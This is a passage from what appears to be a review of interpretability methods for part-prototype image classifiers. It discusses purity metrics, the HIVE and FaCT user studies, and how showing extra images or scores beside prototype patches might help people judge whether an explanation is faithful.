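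Michalski and colleagues let a user sort some of the patches into two groups. Their method copies the part of the network that computes the prototype and trains each copy to respond to one group, while the earlier layers stay fixed. To save the user from checking hundreds of prototypes, it also identifies likely mixtures by looking for clusters among the patches' activations. This search can find a mixture only if the network represents its parts differently. If heads and throats produced nearly identical activations, they would form a single cluster.

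Both methods change the network as well as the figure, so they could make the network easier to understand. But purity compares patches with labels that people placed on birds, so it tests plausibility in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. A row of ten yellow beaks would score perfectly even if the prototype responded only to the colour. To test understanding, researchers could show people the row and ask whether a yellow leaf or a grey beak would activate the prototype more.

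A row of similar patches can be less faithful than a mixed one. If a prototype responds to both suns and dogs, its patches should show both. Leaving out the dogs would make the figure easier to read but would misrepresent what the prototype responds to.

### What the user studies measured

*HIVE* (2021) presents a framework for testing visual explanations on people and applies it to Grad-CAM, BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. Its 19 studies each tested one method on one task with 50 paid online participants, for a total of 950. Most participants knew little about machine learning. Agreement tasks measure how far an explanation persuades people that the network is right, while distinction tasks measure whether it helps them tell right answers from wrong ones.

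People took longer to work through prototype explanations than those from Grad-CAM or BagNet. The ProtoPNet studies lasted 13.6 minutes on average and the ProtoTree studies 10.4, compared with about 7 for the other two methods. The extra time could reflect careful comparison or confusion, so it isn't evidence for or against prototypes.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales, which different people use differently. It also objects that HIVE hides the similarity scores and sorts the prototypes by class, although many of these networks use the scores and compare an image with prototypes from all classes. These objections are fair when HIVE is used to test whether people can follow a prototype network's reasoning, but they matter less when the aim is to find out how convincing the network's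 patches look.

In the FaCT user study, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues asked 38 volunteers to rate from 1 to 5 how clearly sets of ten images showed a single understandable concept. The sets covered 200 FaCT concepts and 60 individual filters from a comparable network. Each FaCT concept appeared in two versions, with and without attribution maps, and no participant saw both versions of the same concept.

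The maps raised ratings by about half a point for early-layer concepts that had averaged 2.5 or less without them. People understood one concept, a curve facing upwards, only with the maps. Some of the gain is probably an artefact of selecting concepts with low ratings. Each participant answered 46 of the 460 questions, so only about four people rated each version. Concepts that four people rated low would tend to get higher ratings from four others, even if the maps made no difference.

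The study also measured participants' opinions rather than their predictions, so someone could give a concept 5 out of 5 and still be wrong about which images activate it. In the ICE study, for example, people who usually misidentified the concepts were about as confident as the others. The small IsoPartFormer pilot did ask people to predict the network's answer.

None of these studies shows that people notice an unfaithful patch. HIVE's distinction tasks come closest, but someone could correctly reject an answer because two patches look different, even if the network had based its score on other pixels. A direct test would give some participants the correct patches and others patches moved to another part of the bird. If both groups trusted the explanations equally, researchers could not use people's approval to judge whether a patch was in the right place.

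### What to show beside a patch

There is at least limited evidence that some additions help. Recovered pictures helped people see why HOG detectors made mistakes, and FaCT's maps improved ratings of some concepts. In Gu and colleagues' experiment, adding low-activation images helped an AI model predict what a feature responds to. People might benefit too, since a row of barred blue wings is easier to interpret beside a plain blue wing that leaves the feature inactive.

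PIP-Net's developers chose patches from real photographs because they believed natural examples inform people better than synthetic images, citing a 2021 study by Borowski and colleagues. The study supports using real patches instead of generated ones, but it doesn't show that a real patch is enough by itself.

A network can also show several patches for each prototype. Michalski and colleagues mention one network that does this and another that separates colour from a prototype's other properties, but they warn that prototypes can still mix features. With several patches, the viewer at least has a chance to notice the mixture, which they can't do with a single patch.

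Nauta and colleagues' importance scores are more specific, but they evaluated the scores, not how well people used them. Numbers for "contrast" and "saturation" may mean little to someone who has never edited a photograph. A simpler display would show the altered images, each with its new similarity score. If a blue wing still matches the prototype after it has been turned purple, the viewer can see that the match doesn't depend on the color blue.
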